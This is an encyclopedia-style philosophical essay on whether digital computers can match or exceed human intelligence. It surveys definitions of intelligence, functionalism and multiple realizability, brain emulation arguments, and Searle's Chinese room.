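# Whether Digital Systems Can Match or Exceed Human Intelligence

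## What it means for a digital system to be intelligent

Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked whether a digital computer can match or exceed human intelligence. The mathematician Alan Turing gave the question its modern form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* separates two questions that people often confuse: whether machines can think at all, and whether their intelligence can reach or pass the human level. A robot as clever as an insect might answer the first question but would not answer the second.

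Whether digital systems can match or exceed human intelligence depends on what someone means by "intelligent", "human level" and "can". People who seem to disagree about computers often disagree about what one of those words means.

### Three ways to define intelligence

Psychologists have offered dozens of definitions of intelligence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, considered good judgement central, while others chose the capacity to profit from experience or to solve new problems. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) collected many of these definitions in *Universal Intelligence* and found that they share an individual dealing with an environment, a goal at which the individual can succeed or fail, and enough novelty that the individual has to learn. Their summary is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of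 environments".

That still leaves open how to tell whether something has the ability. IQ is not a suitable measure for machines, because an IQ score places a person relative to a human population, and a program written only to answer IQ questions might score fairly well while being useless for anything else.

One option is to judge intelligence by behaviour alone. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) does this to examine the argument that intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones. He counts only a system's physical outputs, including those it would produce in other circumstances. He adopts this as a working rule, not a theory of mind, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly" intelligent.

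Another option is to judge intelligence by the process that produces the behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine meant to show that behaviour is not enough. Programmers list every conversation that a person could type in an hour where one party always replies sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each new sentence, it searches again using the whole exchange so far. This lookup-table machine would reply sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

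Block accepts that computers could be intelligent, and that an intelligent machine need not work as people do. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, he says, the intelligence would be the machine's own. He rules out only one kind of process, and admits that he cannot say much about what the right kinds have in common. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes even this limited conclusion, and attributes the lack of intelligence in Block's imagined machine to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

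The remaining option is a formal measure. Legg and Hutter turned their verbal definition into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: any rule that takes the history so far (what the agent observed, did and earned) and gives the next action, or a probability for each action.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of the next observation and the next reward. The goal sits inside the environment, because the rewards define it.
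- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short program; a long random string has none.
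- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of program halves it.

$\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of the weighted rewards. The rewards are weighted because it is impossible to average evenly over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify their choice of weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, the series 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue with 10 or, if it follows a fourth-degree polynomial, with 58. Most people answer 10, and intelligence tests count 58 as wrong.

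A simplified example with two environments shows how the formula works. The first is a coin game from Legg and Hutter, in which the player earns a reward for correctly guessing the number of heads when two fair coins are tossed. If the rewards are scaled so that a perfect run of guesses totals 1, guessing "one head" every time earns 0.5 on average, and always guessing "no heads" earns 0.25. The second environment is a game of chess, worth 1 for a win and nothing otherwise. Suppose the shortest program is 3 bits long for the coin game and 6 bits for chess (real ones would be far longer), which gives weights of 1/8 and 1/64.

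In this example, guessing the number of heads in two coin tosses has a weight of 1/8, and chess has a weight of 1/64. A chess computer that always wins at chess but always guesses "no heads" scores (1/8 × 0.25) + (1/64 × 1), or about 0.047. A generalist that always guesses one head and wins a fifth of its chess games scores higher, with (1/8 × 0.5) + (1/64 × 0.2), or about 0.066. Without the weights, the chess computer would score higher, with 1.25 against the generalist's 0.7.

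So the ranking can depend entirely on the preference for simple environments, which is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind it outright. Legg and Hutter also concede that no program can compute $K$ for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is incomputable too, so a digital system can approach that score but never reach it. Nobody knows how humans would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not do especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Nobody has proved an upper limit for feasible machines, but they point out that if someone did and humans scored above it, that would show something incomputable at work in people.

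Whether a machine counts as intelligent can depend on the definition. Block's conversation machine is as good as a person at an hour's conversation if we judge only its outputs, but it is not intelligent at all if we judge the process that produces them. It would score poorly on Legg and Hutter's formula, as the chess computer does, because conversation is only one of very many kinds of environment. A much larger table that covered a huge range of environments would score well, and Legg and Hutter accept this. In practice the definitions differ less than these cases suggest, because tables of that size could not fit into any machine that people might build. A computer of ordinary size that copes with an open-ended range of new problems must be doing something other than looking up complete answers.

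### Intelligence without consciousness, and the reverse

None of these definitions includes consciousness, meaning subjective experience, such as what it feels like to be in pain or to see red. IBM's Deep Blue played chess at the level of the world champion, but hardly anyone supposes that it felt anything. Deep Blue had only one skill, but a program with broad intelligence and no subjective experience is at least conceivable. One can also imagine a creature that feels pain but doesn't learn or plan. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle attributed feeling but not thought to the lower animals.

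Some philosophers deny that intelligence and conscious experience can exist separately. Descartes denied that animals have feelings because he believed that they did not think. People who dismiss computer intelligence because computers lack feelings make the opposite assumption, that thinking requires feeling. Legg and Hutter treat consciousness as relevant only if it measurably affects performance. That seems right for a question about intelligence, because a system without conscious experience would fail at any task that required it.

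### The human level and beyond

Human-level AI is an artificial system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a typical human can. Superhuman AI exceeds the best humans, either in one field, as the program AlphaGo does in the board game Go, or in nearly all fields. Conventions differ on how far a machine must exceed the best humans to count as superintelligent.

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence by comparison with individual minds. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thinking the same thoughts faster, even a thousand times faster, does not make a machine more intelligent on this scale.

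*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts in virtually every domain. The paper gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building an ASI to solve the problem.

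Legg and Hutter are both co-authors, and the team uses the Legg-Hutter score as a loose basis for treating intelligence as a continuum. But the DeepMind scale counts speed, and it allows a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A very large, well-organised collective of fast human-level programs might therefore qualify as an ASI even if no single program in it were an AI+ in Chalmers's sense.

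Both scales rest on the assumption, which Chalmers makes explicit, that a system can have more or less intelligence. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam reject this assumption in *What is intelligent life?*. They argue that "intelligence" is a label for a mix of separate traits that happened to help human ancestors survive, and that the search for artificial general intelligence is misguided. They may well be right that the traits are separate, but a machine that did better than people at virtually every task would still be superhuman, whether those tasks drew on one ability or on fifty. A belief in many kinds of intelligence can equally lead people to attribute intelligence more widely. Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, takes adaptation to the environment as the common core of most definitions and ascribes some intelligence to both octopuses and machine-learning systems.

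### What makes a system digital

A digital system works by changing discrete symbols according to rules. Turing called such devices discrete-state machines because they jump from one definite state to another. He conceded that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, since everything moves continuously. A light switch, for example, passes through positions between on and off, but for most purposes one can ignore them. Anyone with a table listing the next state for each combination of state and input can predict what the machine will do.

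A computer can make that prediction as well. From this Turing derived the central property of digital computers, their universality. With enough storage and time, and the right program, a digital computer can mimic any discrete-state machine. This property does not depend on electricity. The Analytical Engine that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century would have run on wheels and cards, but apart from speed and storage it would have been equivalent to an electronic computer.

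The universality of computers does not by itself show that they can reproduce mental processes. In the common version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the thesis holds that a Turing machine (Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer) can carry out every effective computation, roughly every procedure that a person could follow by rote. It does not imply that brains work by rote procedures. In the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, the writer is dismayed to find that their own encyclopedia entry claimed that computers can reproduce mental processes if the thesis is correct. That conclusion needs another premise, for instance that a computer can simulate whatever the brain does physically. Legg and Hutter observe that no law of standard physics would prevent such a simulation. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that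 a full account of the mind may need new physics that would prevent it.

The same caution applies to the word "substrate", the physical material in which a process runs. A program can move from one sufficiently powerful digital computer to another, and Genewein and colleagues count this among the advantages that machines have over brains. Substrate independence in the philosophical sense is the stronger claim that intelligence depends on how a system is organised and not on its material, so that silicon could do what neurons do. Universality alone does not establish this claim, which usually rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states.

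### Three senses of "possible"

Turing asked whether "imaginable computers" could play his game well, not whether the machines of 1950 could. The answer depends greatly on which computers count as imaginable.

Something is possible in principle if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and possible in practice if people could build it with the knowledge, materials, energy and time they can actually get. Block's conversation machine is possible in principle but seems physically impossible. By a rough estimate that Block discusses, an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, each of them one of perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful ones. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument needs only logical possibility, which is fair for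 a point about the concept of intelligence. Babbage's engine was physically possible but failed in practice, since he never completed it.

The first two questions are already answered for human-level intelligence, since human brains exist and obey the laws of nature. It is still an open question whether a digital system can match them, and what resources that would take. Physical limits such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information apply to any computer, but Genewein and colleagues note that it is hard to work out from such limits which particular abilities are out of reach.

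Different kinds of evidence bear on different senses of "possible". Philosophical arguments mostly concern whether running a program could, even in principle, amount to intelligence. The physics and chemistry of brains bear on whether neurons do something that no digital device could do, or could do only with a prohibitive amount of energy. Animals with very different or very small brains show how much the particular design matters, and evolutionary history gives some idea of how hard intelligence is to produce. Simulated nervous systems test whether copying a brain's organisation also copies its behaviour. The performance of AI systems is the most direct evidence, because anything a machine already does is possible in every sense. But this evidence covers only tested abilities, and anyone who sides with Block will also want to know how the machine produced its answers.

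## Arguments that intelligence depends on organisation, not material

Turing designed his typed-message game to test intellectual abilities apart from physical ones, so the interrogator could not see, touch or hear the players. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin, even if chemists learned to make a perfect copy of human skin. He did not want to penalise a machine for its looks, just as he would not penalise a person for losing a race against an aeroplane.

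He also attacked what he called a superstition, the importance people often attached to the fact that computers and the nervous system are both electrical. Babbage's Analytical Engine was designed to work without electricity. Computers and nerves both use electricity because it carries signals quickly, and in nerves chemistry matters at least as much. He suggested that anyone looking for real similarities between brains and computers should look instead for "mathematical analogies of function".

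Turing considered the objection that a digital computer might be unable to mimic a brain because the nervous system is continuous, and a small difference in the impulse that reaches a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. He replied with the example of the differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine of the time. A digital computer could not predict exactly what an analyser would print for the value of π. But it could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a probability of 0.55 for 3.14 and smaller probabilities for the others, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

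So to match a system's abilities, a computer has to give the right sort of answer, but not the identical answer every time. That seems correct, but calculating π is much simpler than anything a brain does, so the example doesn't show how closely a computer would have to follow a brain's continuous processes to be as intelligent.

Turing suspected that people were certain machines could never do some things, such as learn from experience or do something really new, because each machine they had seen could serve only one narrow purpose. He attributed many of these machines' limits to their small storage, which is a limit of particular machines rather than of the material they are made from.

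### Putnam's argument from different brains

Someone could accept all this and still hold that thinking is by nature a brain process. In the 1950s, philosophers such as J. J. C. Smart proposed that sensations are identical to brain processes, as water is identical to H<sub>2</sub>O. On this "identity theory", pain might be the firing of certain nerve fibres. If the same holds for every mental state, a silicon machine cannot have beliefs or memories, however well it behaves.

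The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known reply to the identity theory in 1967, and it was reprinted in his collected papers as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He argued that an identity theorist would have to find a single physical and chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain and could not occur in any creature without pain. Mammals, reptiles, molluscs (Putnam thought octopuses certainly feel pain) and any extraterrestrials that can feel pain would all have to share this state. The theory also covers every other mental state, so one counterexample is enough to defeat it. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, but their hunger has a different physical basis, then hunger is not a brain state.

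In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Different physical kinds can realise (that is, produce or make up) at least some kinds of mental state.
2. If different physical kinds can realise a kind of mental state, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one physical kind.

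The conclusion follows from the premises, so most of the dispute is about whether the premises are true. Putnam defended the claim about different physical kinds as very probable. He admitted that evolution sometimes arrives at the same structure twice. The eyes of octopuses and mammals, for example, are almost identical, although they evolved from different kinds of cells. He allowed that evolution everywhere in the universe might also lead to one physical basis for pain, but thought this an ambitious assumption. He did not compare the two animals' brains, which are laid out very differently.

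Putnam's main example is pain, which is a feeling, so it has more to do with consciousness than with intelligence. Memory is a better example for intelligence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts human memory, which depends on the hippocampus, with the memory of bees, which depends on very different structures called mushroom bodies.

If that is right, memory is a case of multiple realization, because existing brains do the same job in different ways. Multiple realizability is the weaker claim that different physical things could do the job, whether or not they exist, such as a silicon implant that took over part of someone's memory. Putnam's conclusion needs only the weaker claim. But animals provide evidence only about what neurons can do in different arrangements, so extending the claim to silicon requires a further argument.

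Some philosophers doubt that there are many actual cases of different structures producing the same ability. In one experiment, scientists redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see to some extent. A different structure seemed to have taken over vision. Sceptics reply that the ability was not quite the same, because these ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, and that the structure was less different than it first seemed, because their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex.

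The ferrets illustrate a difficulty with the whole debate, which is that a physical difference matters only if it is relevant. Human and bee memory look very different at the level of brain regions but more alike at the level of cells. Someone who doubts the argument from the ferrets need not doubt that machines can be intelligent, but can fairly say that no animal shows intelligence without neurons.

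### Functionalism

If hunger in a human and hunger in an octopus have no physical state in common, something else must make them both hunger. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, reject similar behaviour as the explanation because behaviour depends on many mental states at once. For example, a thirsty person who believes the water is poisoned does not drink it.

They also reject identifying mental states with physical states, for three reasons. First, brains are flexible, so an injury early in life can lead a right-handed person to use the right half of the brain for language, which the left half usually handles. Second, unrelated species that face similar problems may have evolved similar psychology despite different physiology. Third, for any link between a mental state and a brain state, it seems likely that someone could build a machine with the same psychology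 but without that brain state.

Functionalists try to avoid both problems by defining a mental state by its role. In *What is functionalism*, Block compares such definitions with those of a carburettor, which is whatever mixes fuel and air in an engine, and a kidney, which biologists define partly by its role in filtering blood. On this view, thirst is roughly the state that tends to result from a lack of water, leads someone who believes there is water in the tap to go to it, and goes away when they drink.

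Putnam made the idea more exact with what he called a machine table. For each state and set of inputs, the table gives the probability of each possible next state and output. A turnstile is a simple example. When it is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push does nothing. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. The table defines "locked" only by what a coin and a push do in that state, so a turnstile with a steel ratchet and one with an electronic catch can be in the same state.

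Putnam suggested that being able to feel pain means having a machine table of the right kind, and that being in pain means receiving certain inputs. The table would have to include something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience, both of which also matter to intelligence. Putnam remarked that a body with a soul, if there are such things, could also have a machine table, so the table need not describe a purely physical system.

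Block and Fodor thought this version of functionalism failed. A system can be in only one state of its table at a time, but a person can have a thought and a feeling at the same moment. If one person is most likely to say "damn" after stubbing a toe and another to say "darn", their pains count as different types of state by the table's strict standards. A table is also a finite list, but a person could in principle believe an unlimited number of things (that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, and so on).

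These problems affect one definition of mental states and do not show that computers cannot have them. Block and Fodor allow that mental states might correspond to a computer's "computational states", such as having just proved a certain theorem. There can be any number of such states. They also note that one automaton can do the work of several that run in parallel.

A deeper worry about functionalism is that two systems might have the same organisation and yet differ in what they feel, or that one might feel nothing. This is a serious problem for a functionalist theory of pain, but much less of a problem for a theory of memory or reasoning. If a system can store a fact, recall it when it is relevant and use it to solve a new problem, it remembers the fact in the sense that matters for intelligence.

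The arguments for functionalism do not prove it. Putnam later argued that systems with different computational organisation can share the same mental state, and so used multiple realizability against the theory he had once used it to support. The case also risks circularity, because Block and Fodor assume that a machine could have the same psychology as an organism. This assumption is reasonable in an argument against the identity theory, but it is not evidence that machines can be intelligent.

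### Psychology as a science of its own

*Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) extended the argument from single mental states to psychology as a whole. Its first example was Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. The law covers monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or a signed cheque. Each exchange is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics, but the similarity between them is economic, and a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list of unrelated items.

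Fodor thought that psychology is in the same position. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the example of an American pedestrian who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict that the next digit will be another 1. The prediction works however the pedestrian learned the number, and whichever neurons and muscles are involved. A scientist who described only the neurons and muscles would miss this pattern.

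If Fodor is right, the laws of reasoning and memory could apply to things without neurons, so a single science of intelligence could cover both people and machines. He thought it increasingly likely that the generalisations of psychology could apply to automata that have no neurology. But he treated this as an empirical question that depended on progress in computer simulation, and his argument does not show that such machines exist.

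### Identities that hold for one species at a time

Defenders of the identity theory have a good reply to Putnam. Their theory never required a mental state to be the same brain state in all creatures. The philosopher David Lewis made this point in 1969 with the example of a lottery. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can all be true, despite seeming to contradict each other, if each week has one winning number and it was 03 this week and 61 last week. In the same way, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Physicists already accept something similar about temperature, which in a gas is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but which a vacuum can also have despite containing no molecules.

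Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, gives a general version of this reply:

$$T(x) \rightarrow \big(M(x) \leftrightarrow P(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is any system, $T$ is a type of physical structure, $M$ is a mental property and $P$ is a physical property. The formula means that if a system has structure $T$, it has $M$ exactly when it has $P$. Kim adds that this holds as a matter of natural law. The same $M$ can correspond to a different $P$ in a different type of structure. The types may have to be narrower than species, and an individual may change type over time.

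This reply saves a form of the identity theory, but that form no longer counts against machine intelligence, because $T$ can be a type of computer. Kim himself discusses an engineer who wants to build a device with a certain psychology. For each psychological state, the engineer has to design a physical state that occurs in the device exactly when the psychological state does. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) allows that the state with the right causes and effects, which was discovered to be neural activity in people, might instead have been a pattern of currents on a silicon chip or the state of an enormous collection of beer cans.

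Putnam's supporters and these critics disagree about whether human, octopus and machine memory would be one state or three, but neither position rules out machine memory. Kim also concludes that kinds with many different physical bases are not proper scientific kinds, though McClamrock disputes this in *Emergence Unscathed*. If Kim is right, there may be no single science of intelligence that covers both brains and computers. Engineers might then learn less from neuroscience than they hope, but this would not prevent them from building intelligent computers.

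### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The arguments so far are mostly about how to classify mental states. In 1980 Pylyshyn described a case that deals more directly with how a brain works. He was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who denies that running a program is enough for understanding. Pylyshyn imagined replacing more and more of a person's brain cells with chips, each programmed to respond to inputs just as the original cell did. For intelligence, the case works like this:

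1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip. Whatever signals arrive, the chip sends out the same signals at the same times as the neuron would have, and experience changes its responses in the same way.
2. The neighbouring neurons receive the signals that they would have received anyway, so they respond as they would have anyway. The rest of the brain works as before.
3. The surgeon replaces a second neuron, then a third. The same reasoning applies each time, whether the neighbours are neurons or chips.
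4. After the last replacement there are no neurons left, but the muscles still receive the same signals. The person talks, plans and solves problems as well as ever.

Pylyshyn's own point was about meaning. He suggested that, on Searle's view, the person would keep talking normally but at some stage stop meaning anything by it, which Pylyshyn found hard to believe. An argument about intelligence alone can leave that question aside. It also doesn't require gradual replacement, because if every chip matches its neuron, the surgeon could replace them all at once.

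The finished brain would count as intelligent by its behaviour. It would also avoid Block's objection to the lookup-table machine, since it would work out its answers through the same network of interactions as before, rather than find them in a list of complete conversations. And because it would be a network of digital devices, Turing's point about universality implies that a single digital computer with enough speed and storage could do the same work.

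The argument depends almost entirely on whether a chip can replace the first neuron. The chip has to reproduce everything the neuron does that affects other cells, including releasing and absorbing chemicals. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that this is much harder than it sounds and might require something very like a neuron. The match need not be perfect, because small deviations might change what the person says without making the person any less clever, which is similar to Turing's point about the differential analyser. But if no chip could come close enough, the case would show only what would happen if one could.

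### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers argues from the whole brain instead of single neurons. An emulation, in his sense, is a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
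4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

"AI" again means at least average human intelligence, and "before long" means within centuries. The things that might prevent AI are disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate efforts to stop it.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Other organs of the body seem to fit this description, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Critics of this view have to hold that something in the brain is not mechanical. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. A dualist might say that a non-physical mind affects what the brain does. But dualism alone is not enough because, as Putnam noticed, a soul could have a machine table too. The dualist also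 has to show that the soul's contribution follows no pattern a machine could reproduce.

The claim that we will be able to emulate the brain depends on two others: that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes to any desired accuracy, and that simulating those processes is enough to emulate any machine. Critics have to deny one of these, or deny that people will ever have the means to emulate a brain. Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, so he denies that any computation could reproduce human thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols.

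Chalmers replies that AI does not have to be a conventional computer program, or even a computer. If the brain uses special quantum processes, engineers could build devices that use them too. This is a fair defence of artificial intelligence in general, but not of digital intelligence, because if Penrose were right, the artificial brain could not be a digital computer. Dreyfus's objection is less of an obstacle, because digital computers can simulate the alternative that Chalmers mentions on his behalf, a network of simple connected units.

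The remaining claim is that an emulation of the brain would be AI. Chalmers considers this true almost by definition, since an emulation behaves roughly as a human does and he measures intelligence by behaviour. A critic has to say that something could reproduce both the behaviour and the internal processes and still not be intelligent. Searle would say that it might lack understanding. Chalmers also cites Block, but Block's lookup-table machine is not an emulation, because it copies the brain's outputs without copying its processes. Chalmers also believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the important inner aspects of a mind, though the emulation argument does not depend on this.

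The words "before long" have the weakest support. If a computer can simulate physical processes to any degree of accuracy, then emulating a brain is possible in principle, but it does not follow that anyone will have a big enough computer even in a thousand years. For the timing, Chalmers relies on the general progress of science and technology. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He based those estimates on his view of the history of AI, in which finding the right algorithms had been a bigger obstacle than hardware, and not on the emulation argument.

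None of these arguments settles how much of the brain's organisation a machine would have to copy. A fairly modest computer might be enough if intelligence depends only on the broad pattern of processing, but an enormous amount of computation could be needed if it depends on the detailed chemistry of every neuron. A machine that can emulate a brain in principle may also be too slow to be useful. Turing estimated that the Analytical Engine would have been about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer, itself one of the slower machines of 1950. With enough storage, the Engine could run a brain emulation, if such a program exists, but it might need more than a human lifetime to produce a single sentence.

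## Arguments that no computer program could be intelligent

Pylyshyn's example of the chips was a reply to Searle (1980), who argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that nothing could think or understand solely because it runs the right program. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he considers people to be machines. He says an artificial nervous system could think too if it resembled a human one closely enough. Even Martians with a quite different chemistry might think, just as photosynthesis might be possible without chlorophyll.

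Other critics claim that people can do things that no program will ever do. Any such inability would limit machine intelligence in a way that a lack of understanding might not, because a computer that understands nothing might still solve every problem that a person can.

### The Chinese room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and storms out without paying. People who hear this story say that the man did not eat the hamburger, although that is not in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

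To test this, Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. He does not know that the first batch contains background information, the second a story and the third questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. In time, he and the people who write the rules become so good at this that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. When the people outside ask him about stories in English, his answers are no better than the Chinese ones, but he understands them.

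In *Can Computers Think?* (1984), Searle turns this story into an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols according to their form, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have semantic contents. Thoughts are about things, such as Kansas City or a cold beer.
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics. Rules for handling symbols do not by themselves give the symbols a meaning.
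4. So no program is enough by itself to give a system a mind.

The Chinese room supports the third premise. The man has all the rules, but the rules do not include the meaning of any symbol. A computer that runs the same program has nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that it does not understand Chinese either. Faster computers and cleverer programs would make no difference, because they would still only handle symbols according to rules.

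According to the "systems reply", the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even if the man does not. Similarly, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Some defenders say he would now contain a second, Chinese-speaking subsystem. Searle replies that this subsystem would know only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle", whereas the English-speaking part of him knows that the stories are about hamburgers. He adds that the stomach also processes information in some sense, and that nobody thinks it understands anything.

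A person can carry out a process that has abilities the person knows nothing about. Suppose that someone memorises a strong chess program as rules for turning long numbers into other long numbers, without knowing that the numbers stand for chess positions. The process in their head would be very good at chess, and by following it they could beat grandmasters without knowing that they were playing. The man's ignorance of Chinese therefore does not prove that the process of following the memorised rulebook lacks understanding. It does not prove that the process has understanding either, and Searle can fairly complain that the systems reply assumes that it does.

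The story also leaves out how much work is involved. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) does roughly 200 billion sums to produce each word or part of a word. A man doing one sum a second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to do the same. Anyone's intuition about what such a process could or could not understand is therefore hard to trust.

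The "robot reply" is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and motorized limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with real hamburgers. Searle answers by imagining the room, with himself in it, inside the robot's skull. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's arms, but he knows none of this and still only follows rules. He also points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough by itself. That is a fair point against the thesis he attacks, but a robot controlled by a digital computer would still be a digital system. His ignorance of the causal connections also does not settle whether they can give a symbol its meaning, which is a question for a theory of meaning.

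Searle gives a similar answer to people who suggest simulating every firing neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, he says, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce understanding. Yet in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (2002) accepts that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations, as it can simulate the weather. A good enough simulation that controlled a voice and a pair of hands could presumably do a person's intellectual work.

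In the same paper, Searle also objects that nothing is a computer in itself. People have to treat some physical states as 0s and others as 1s, and with enough ingenuity they could describe the moving molecules in a wall as a word processor. He admits that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but insists that computation would still depend on someone's interpretation. This may be a problem for the theory that the brain is a computer, but it is not much of a problem for machine intelligence. A chess computer wins its games however people label its voltages, and labeling a wall's molecules does not enable it to answer questions.

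Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, not intelligence in the sense of problem-solving ability. He assumes that the program's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument cannot show that a computer couldn't produce such answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the broader conclusion that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. Even if this is true, a cure for a disease found by a computer would still work. Someone could define intelligence to require understanding, but then a machine might outperform people at everything and still not count as intelligent.

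### What the rulebook has to contain

Searle says little about what is in the rulebook. If it were just a list of conversations, the room would be a version of Block's lookup-table machine, which replies sensibly but, according to Block, has no intelligence. Block's objection does concern intelligence, and it is not only about conversation. Block argues that an intelligent creature could have eyes that send its brain pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper. Only a finite number of sequences of such pictures are possible in a limited time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence. They could then build a robot that acted as intelligently as a person in every situation but only ever looked up what to do.

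The difficulty is the size of the list. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) considers a conversation of only 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>400</sup>, such conversations. A 100-word reply takes about 1,300 bits to store, so the whole list would need about 10<sup>403</sup> bits, while the observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

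Most of those strings are nonsense, and a cleverer design could leave them out. Block also suggests storing the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each possible remark, which avoids much repetition. But if the interrogator can choose from 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences at each turn, as in an estimate Block discusses for an hour's conversation, the tree has 10<sup>90</sup> branches by the interrogator's sixth remark. Another of Block's suggestions is to use Basic English, which has only 850 words, but that still allows more 28-word strings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

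Block admits such economies only postpone the explosion. He hopes they would postpone it long enough, since a machine that imitates an ordinary person can sometimes lose the thread, ramble or complain about the test. He also speculates that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the whole table could fit in something the size of a head.

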